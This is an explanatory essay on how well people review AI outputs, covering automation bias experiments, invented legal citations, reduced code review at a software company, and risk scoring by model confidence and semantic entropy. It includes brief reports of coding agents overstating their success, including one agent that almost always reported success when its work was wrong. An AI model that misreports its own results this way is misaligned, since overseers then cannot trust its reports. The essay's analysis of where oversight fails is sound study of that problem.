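Suppose the system improves, errors become rare, and the reviewer becomes more lenient, so the false alarm rate drops to 2%. If $d'$ is still 1.8, then $z(\text{catch rate})$ is 1.80 − 2.05, or −0.25, which gives a catch rate of about 40%. The reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones as well as before, but misses 60% of the errors instead of 30%.

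Such leniency can be a reasonable response to rare errors rather than laziness. If missing an error is six times as bad as a false alarm and 8% of outputs are wrong, this reviewer's best cut-off catches about 70% of errors and wrongly flags about 10% of correct outputs. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, the best cut-off catches about 40% of errors and wrongly flags about 2% of correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 80 errors, strict reviewer | 20 errors, strict reviewer | 20 errors, lenient reviewer |
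|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 56 | 14 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| False alarms | 92 | 98 | 20 |

The lenient reviewer misses fewer errors than the strict one did when errors were common, but only because the system now makes fewer. Review now removes 8 errors per 1,000 outputs, down from 56. Leniency is a mistake if the remaining errors are more serious than the old ones, or if the reviewer underestimates how common errors are.

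### What reviewers catch when they can see the source

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which they asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and workers had to judge whether the figure was right. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models make.

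| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but most people still accepted the figure that broke them. Accuracy was even lower, at 21%, on a correct figure that only someone who understood emissions accounting would recognise as correct. People were therefore more likely to reject the correct figure than the one that broke the rules, so their sensitivity on these two tables was below zero. Two tables are too few for a general estimate, but the result weakens the claim that people know standards that the system lacks, because a reviewer can have a standard on the screen and still not understand it.

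Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. Having to enter corrections seems to have made people more lenient without changing how well they could tell correct figures from incorrect ones.

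About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so suspicion helped participants score well. In a workplace where one output in fifty is wrong, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms.

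The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but contrary to expectation, this made no difference to how people judged the rest. A few good results at the start did not make them trust the system more, though ten figures are too few to show what months of good results would do.

### Checking a system that knows more than the reviewer

Reviewing is harder when people can't tell from the source whether an answer is right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People first guessed on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was right most of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

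People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. If they had always accepted the model's direct answer, they would have been right 75% of the time.

The detailed results explain the four-point loss. People got the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, or roughly 100 out of 576. When they disagreed with the model, they were therefore right only about four times in ten, and their $d'$ was about 0.6. These figures overstate how often people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation.

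Cross-examination sometimes worked. In 40 of the 72 cases, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that this would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave people much more time and let them use outside sources. They recruited 106 freelancers, paid them at least $17.50 a question, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. The freelancers saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. After this research, they were right on 74% of questions. Those who also received a list of points to investigate from GPT-4 were right on 73%.

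Hours of research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias can be a failure to look for contrary evidence at all, but both groups did look for it.

Recchia and colleagues chose questions their participants would find difficult, so the results don't apply to experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models. Newer ones are more accurate, which makes it even harder for a non-expert to do better than someone who accepts every answer.

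An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or models alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This works well as long as people can answer questions the model gets wrong, but there are fewer of those questions as models improve.

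### Whether people and AI do better together

There is good evidence that people can contribute something on cases that AI gets wrong. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average, and working with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B raised them by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved on their unaided performance even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

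These participants solved problems with a model, while a reviewer usually receives a finished answer. Working through a problem may make the model's errors easier to notice, but the study did not compare the two ways of working.

Most experiments don't find that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

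A well-known 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers mostly covered older systems that classified or predicted things rather than generating text. Its corresponding figures were 0.64 and −0.23. The two analyses have almost no studies in common, so the pattern has persisted despite a nearly complete change in the technology.

The 2024 analysis also found that a person and an AI working together usually did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the rule for overrides, because a person who is better at the task is more likely to be right when they disagree with the system, and probably knows better when to disagree.

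The new figures don't settle how well human review works. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, and the effects varied greatly between experiments. The papers cover many kinds of collaboration, including writing and brainstorming, and few resemble an editor approving drafts. The comparison is also demanding because it uses whichever option turned out best, which an employer would have to guess beforehand. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step.

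Results were better where people and AI took on different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense. If the AI drafts a contract and a lawyer decides what the client needs from it, the lawyer doesn't have to judge when to overrule the AI on the same question.

### Experts doing their own work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of those nine studies used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who judged such things as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on work that wasn't part of their job, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. The evidence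 of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

It isn't clear whether the experts did better because they knew more or because they cared more. Their tasks may also have been easier, since people in many of the studies that found bias had to predict the future. A small study of busy specialists can also easily miss a bias. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to apply catch rates from online workers to radiologists or engineers.

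Experts are also at risk when they read a wrong conclusion before looking at the evidence, whoever wrote it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, describes an experiment in which physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those who received correct advice. Part of that gap must be because the correct advice helped. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or from a human colleague, so a special faith in machines does not explain the physicians' errors.

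Staff who judge work done for their own organisation have the strongest claim to know context that the system lacks. Epoch's employees could see that the model's chart was too crowded because they knew what their charts were for. But no experiment described here measured how often experts notice poor judgement, which is hard to measure without an answer key. The catch rates in this section all come from checkable tasks, where reviewers can often look something up. Reviewers would probably do no better on tasks where they can't look anything up.

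### What an output leaves out

Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the text marks them. A reviewer can confirm that every sentence in a report is true and approve it without realizing that something is missing.

Shin tested how often models leave out something important because the instructions concern something else. He wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When he asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the second one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

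The scenarios were artificial, and AI judges scored the responses. The effect ranged from minimal to complete across the models tested, and one leading model reliably reported dangers that it hadn't been asked about.

People make the same kind of mistake. Shin describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. Many of them had looked straight at it. In another study, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in an eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

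If the reviewer and the AI system both examine a scan to answer a question about a nodule, both are likely to miss a collapsed lung. Such errors are correlated, meaning the reviewer tends to fail on the same cases as the system. Where correlated errors are common, the argument that people and AI err on different cases is much weaker. The reviewer could avoid this by examining the scan without the narrow question in mind, but that means redoing most of the work.

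Reviewers find it easier to delete something wrong than to notice something missing. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations* tested this with professional annotators who marked parts of videos for anonymisation.

Of the 78 people in that 2024 study, a third worked without AI, a third used a system that marked items only when its confidence was fairly high, and a third used one that marked items even when its confidence was low. People in the last group worked faster and missed less, because they mainly had to remove false alarms.

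*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised study in which clinicians saw either all of a model's predictions or only the more reliable ones. Withholding the less reliable predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has. Perhaps some clinicians took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

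### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Automation leaves the operator to watch for rare faults and take over when they occur. But people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't practise. Operators at the time could rely on what they had learned from running plants by hand, but Bainbridge warned that the next generation would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

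The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during the examination. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

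The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or alarming. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to highlight something, a habit that is perhaps easier to break than a lost skill is to relearn.

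The experiment with video annotators provides some support. When the researchers removed the AI for everyone, the people who had worked with the cautious system showed signs that it had trained them badly, but those who had worked with the eager system did not. The effect therefore seems to depend on how much searching the system leaves to the person.

Loss of skill lowers a reviewer's sensitivity ($d'$), while rare errors make the reviewer more lenient, and the two effects add up. If $d'$ fell from 1.8 to 1.5 and the false alarm rate stayed at 2%, the catch rate would fall from 40% to 29%. An employer might not notice, because improvements in the AI system would keep the total number of errors low.

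### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide the best public record of human review failing. Lawyers are responsible for what they file and can look up a citation in minutes. Yet in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

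Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In late December 2025 it contained about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British count by Lee, a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

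The problem of invented citations in legal filings may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Part of the fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. Besides the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database has 944 from earlier years, up from about 712 at the end of 2025. If Charlotin is still finding old cases at that rate, the counts for recent quarters will grow too. He largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers are filing fewer invented citations because AI systems produce fewer, not because people have become better at catching them.

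Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, as Hicks notes, so no professional reviewed the filing. But the database also includes many lawyers, and some officials whose job is to check other people's arguments. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia sent a case back to the trial court because of invented and misrepresented authorities. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on them. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that cited nonexistent authorities.

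Some of the lawyers had used products made for legal research and may have trusted them for that reason. These tools search real legal documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which they still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

We can't calculate the catch rate from these numbers because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, or how many the courts also missed. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered, and courts handle an enormous number of filings. The database does show that review sometimes fails even when the check is easy and the reviewer's reputation is at stake.

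Court cases over AI errors also test the claim that responsibility makes human review worthwhile. Courts can punish the person who signed a filing, but they can't punish a language model. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Alabama imposed costs of $17,200 on a lawyer over five invented cases and three false quotations, restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the matter to the bar. But the number of court cases involving such errors rose steeply in 2025, two years after the well-publicised sanctions in *Mata*. Far more people were using AI by then, and there might have been even more cases without the sanctions.

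Experiments have not found that incentives help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, and Recchia and colleagues told half of the people in their first experiment about a possible £6 bonus, but neither offer improved accuracy. A small bonus motivates people less than the fear of losing a licence, and it can't help someone who lacks the knowledge to spot the error. A stronger incentive might well have led a lawyer who never looked up a citation to check it.

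Every case in the database is also an error that somebody eventually caught, often a judge or the opposing side. Opponents have an advantage over the lawyer who wrote the draft with AI, because they have a strong reason to look for mistakes and no attachment to the text. But they catch invented cases because anyone can confirm that a case doesn't exist. Hicks also describes AI-written arguments that subtly damage the client's own position, which opponents have no reason to point out and no database records.

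## How to organise human review when there is too much to check

In the experiments above, people examined every output. In a workplace, AI systems can produce more than reviewers have time to read, so somebody has to decide which outputs are released unread. Software companies offer the best evidence on what happens then, because their systems log who reviewed each change and whether the reviewer wrote anything.

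### What happens to review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main program. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

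The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If the volume and share figures start at roughly the same time, those 100 grew to 310, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. Careful review continued, and the number of pull requests with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, mostly because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout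 and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or the old human reviews had caught little. But neither measure detects undiscovered security holes, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Their results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely at this one company but can't rule out a slow one.

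Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few very prolific contributors probably account for it.

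In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined whether the extra code reaches users. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

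Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages of the work that still depend on people. Their model fits the data best when AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so that extra code adds little unless people also do more reviewing, testing and launching. They infer this from the pattern, because they didn't measure how long code waited for a reviewer. Some developers may have had no reason to release more often, and deciding what to build can delay a release as easily as reviewing the code can. The direct evidence that review fell behind comes from He and colleagues. Demirer and colleagues studied a far larger group and show that something after the writing stage limits output.

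### Which outputs are worth reviewing

A review is worth its cost if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost:

$$p \times L \times c > k$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the output is wrong, $L$ is the loss if the error gets through, $c$ is the reviewer's catch rate for that kind of error, and $k$ is the cost of the review.

Suppose a company uses AI to write letters to customers. Each review costs €10 in staff time, an error that reaches a customer costs €500 on average, and reviewers catch 70% of errors. If a letter has probability $p$ of containing an error, reviewing it saves $p$ × €350 on average, which exceeds the cost of the review when $p$ is above 2.9%. If 8% of letters contain an error, the company should review all of them. If an error costs only €100, the average review saves €5.60, less than it costs, and only letters with more than a 14% chance of an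 error are worth checking.

False alarms raise the threshold a little. If the false alarm rate is 10% and each needless rewrite of a correct letter costs €20, the threshold in the first case rises from 2.9% to 3.4%.

When reviewers' time is fixed, the company should rank outputs by $p \times L \times c$ per minute of review and work down the list until time runs out. The outputs most likely to be wrong won't always come first. A letter with a 2% chance of a €10,000 mistake has an expected loss of €200, while one with a 30% chance of a €100 mistake has an expected loss of €30.

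The catch rate also matters. The people Beck and colleagues tested caught most misspelt or invented figures but fewer than a third of those that broke accounting rules. Applying the formula mechanically would steer those reviewers away from the errors they understand least. It is better to send such cases to an accountant, whose higher catch rate may justify the higher cost.

Experts may choose cases in a similar way if they are free to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and on the AI's known weaknesses. Borderline cases are a sensible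 choice under the formula, because a one-point mistake matters more to a student on the pass mark than to one far above it. But these were small design workshops, and they don't show whether selective checking caught more marking errors.

### How much selection gains

The system from earlier sections makes 80 errors in 1,000 outputs. In this example, reviewers have time to read 200 of those outputs and catch 70% of the errors in them. For simplicity, we treat every error as equally serious.

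If reviewers choose the 200 at random, they will see 16 errors on average and catch about 11. If they can score outputs by risk, and the 200 riskiest contain 60% of the errors, or 48, they will catch about 34. That is three times as many for the same work, and 60% of the 56 they would catch by reading all 1,000.

The other 46 errors still pass. Reviewers missed 14 of them, and the remaining 32 were in outputs nobody read. Even a perfect reviewer given the same 200 outputs would let those 32 through.

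### Estimating which outputs are wrong

The gain depends on how well the risk score separates wrong outputs from correct ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. If the risk scores of wrong and correct outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the worked example needs an AUROC of about 0.81.

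| AUROC | Errors among the 200 riskiest | Caught | Still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice) | 16 | 11 | 69 |
| 0.58 | 22 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.81 | 48 | 34 | 46 |
| 0.88 | 60 | 42 | 38 |

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. A well-calibrated model would be right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of a task that involved guessing a person's age at death, they put their chance of being right at 34% when it was about 10%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. It can arise simply because confidence follows difficulty only loosely,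 and so changes less than accuracy does. This makes stated confidence less useful to a company choosing what to review, because it is most misleading on the work most likely to be wrong.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average of $(\text{confidence}-\text{outcome})^2$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than this guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,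 one of the newer ones, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure test of calibration. A company can't assume that a recent model will report low confidence when it is guessing.

Agents are much harder to rely on than models answering questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a second copy of each model to read the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked.

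| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is easier to fix than the low AUROC. If estimates of 75% are right a third of the time, a company can learn this from past results and read 75% as 33%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this kind of statistical correction removed almost all of the calibration error. But the correction doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it can't help reviewers choose which 200 outputs to check. In the worked example, an AUROC of 0.58 would raise the number of errors caught only from 11 to 16.

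These models are about a year old, and newer agents may judge their own work better. But the overconfidence appears on more than one test. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business-management software and almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. The software rejected badly formed commands but didn't warn about poor business decisions, so nothing during the task indicated a problem.

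A second kind of score comes from asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence in three open models on 17 sets of questions. Agreement alone was usually the weaker signal, but an equal mix of the two worked better than either. With only two answers per question, the mix had an average AUROC of 0.84 in mathematics, 0.80 in science and engineering, 0.75 in the humanities, and only 0.65 in law. With eight answers, the mathematics score rose to 0.88. Del and colleagues suggest that the models do best in mathematics because developers concentrated their reinforcement learning there.

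Counting agreement is harder when answers are sentences, since "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sampling ten answers and grouping those that imply each other. If a share $q_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

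$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

Semantic entropy is zero when ten answers all have the same meaning. If five mean one thing, three another and two a third, it is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is making something up. A longer text must first be split into claims, with questions written for each one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the same calculation on exact wording.

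The grouping step can go wrong. In one case, some answers gave a television service's exact launch date and others gave only the year. The method treated these as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every output, so some developers train a separate predictor instead. The predictor learns from past examples which patterns in the model's internal activity tend to come before an error, and checks for them while the model answers. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), such predictors need less computation than repeated sampling. However, they require labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and Farquhar and colleagues found that theirs became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question.

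All these figures come from questions with known answers, and the methods probably transfer poorly to judgement tasks. Ten different drafts of a chart may all be good, and the council's road report may recommend repainting the wrong junction in every one of its ten drafts. For such work, a simple record of which kinds of assignment reviewers have sent back may predict problems better than any of the model's self-reports, although none of these studies tested that.

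### Confident errors and the need for a random sample

Repeated sampling can detect an error only if the model's answers vary. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) isolated these errors by collecting wrong answers that kept the same meaning over 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones, which is about as good as choosing at random and sometimes worse. Predictors trained on the model's internal activity did better, but they were also less accurate on the consistent errors.

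Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones. Tan and colleagues tested older open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's best systems. If it does, risk scores based on agreement will become less useful as models improve, because they will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

A company that reviews only high-risk outputs would see many errors in them and conclude that the risk score works, but it would learn nothing about the outputs it doesn't review. Reviewers therefore need to read some low-risk outputs chosen at random.

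In the worked example, suppose reviewers read the 160 riskiest outputs and 40 picked at random from the other 840. They would catch about 31 errors instead of 34, a fairly small loss. They would expect to find only one error in a single batch of 40 low-risk outputs, which is too few to estimate the error rate. After ten batches, they would have found about 12 errors in 400 low-risk outputs, or 3%. Dividing by the catch rate of 70% gives an estimated true error rate of 4.3%, though with so few errors the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. If it were 8%, the risk score would be worthless, because the outputs it rated low-risk would contain errors as often as the average output.

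### Making each review more effective

Companies can also improve what happens once a reviewer has an output on the screen.

One option is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people stop and think. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so busy staff may be reluctant to use them. Deciding first also doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the people who questioned GPT-3.5 had guessed first and still missed most of its errors.

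The method suits short decisions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. A reviewer won't write a whole report before reviewing one, but could spend two minutes listing what a good report should cover, then compare the list with the draft. This might catch omissions, which are otherwise hard to see, though it needs testing.

A second option is to make AI output quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. A link to the exact table cell a figure came from, or a quotation next to the claim it supports, makes checking easier in a way that a general account of how the system reached its answer does not.

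The time saved by better evidence can help more than any improvement in the catch rate. If better evidence halved the time per review in the worked example, reviewers could read the 400 riskiest outputs instead of 200 and would catch about 46 errors instead of 34. To catch as many in the original 200, they would need a catch rate of about 95%. This calculation assumes that reviewers are just as careful when they work faster. A company has to verify this, because reviews also get faster when reviewers silently approve outputs.

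Planting known errors in the material is a way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener that the image was a test. This also makes targets less rare, which matters because people miss rare targets more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

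A company needs to plant a fair number of errors to get a useful estimate of how many its reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about nine for 70 out of 100. The errors also have to resemble real ones. A company that planted only mistyped figures in Beck's emissions tables would not have learned that its reviewers didn't understand the accounting rules. For judgement tasks, the company first has to establish that the planted work is bad, for example by using drafts that several experts independently rejected. It also has to remove every planted error after the review.

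AI critics, models that look for faults and report them to a human reviewer, are the most promising of these methods for long or technical outputs. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

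The wording of a reviewing model's instructions affects how confident it is in the code it reviews. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs instead of judging whether code was correct, the share of failed tasks that got a confident forecast of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the reviewer judging correctness gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% and pointed out that a later function would drop the new field from the program's output, a claim that a human reviewer can check in a minute. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instruction lowered confidence in good and bad code alike, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. For the other two models, confidence fell further on bad code than on good, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

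A critic can also mislead. When Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers a GPT-4-generated list of points to investigate, the freelancers' accuracy did not improve. GPT-4 had also produced the answers, and a list of topics is much less useful than a specific fault and its location. A critic may also replace the reviewer instead of assisting them. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review grew as human review shrank.

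### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score people for credit or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight measures must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which it is used.

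Under the article, the people in charge of oversight must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

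Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. For other systems, an organisation could comply by reviewing a well-chosen fraction of outputs, if that is proportionate to the risk. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one.

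The Act as published in 2024 applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Guides written before that proposal give only the earlier dates, so an organisation should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act.

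### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He compared the oversight required by 41 policies with the evidence on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't perform it. The policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because a promise of human oversight reassures the public without fixing the flaws. They also shift blame from the officials who chose the system, and the company that sold it, to the front-line worker who failed to correct it.

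Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it.

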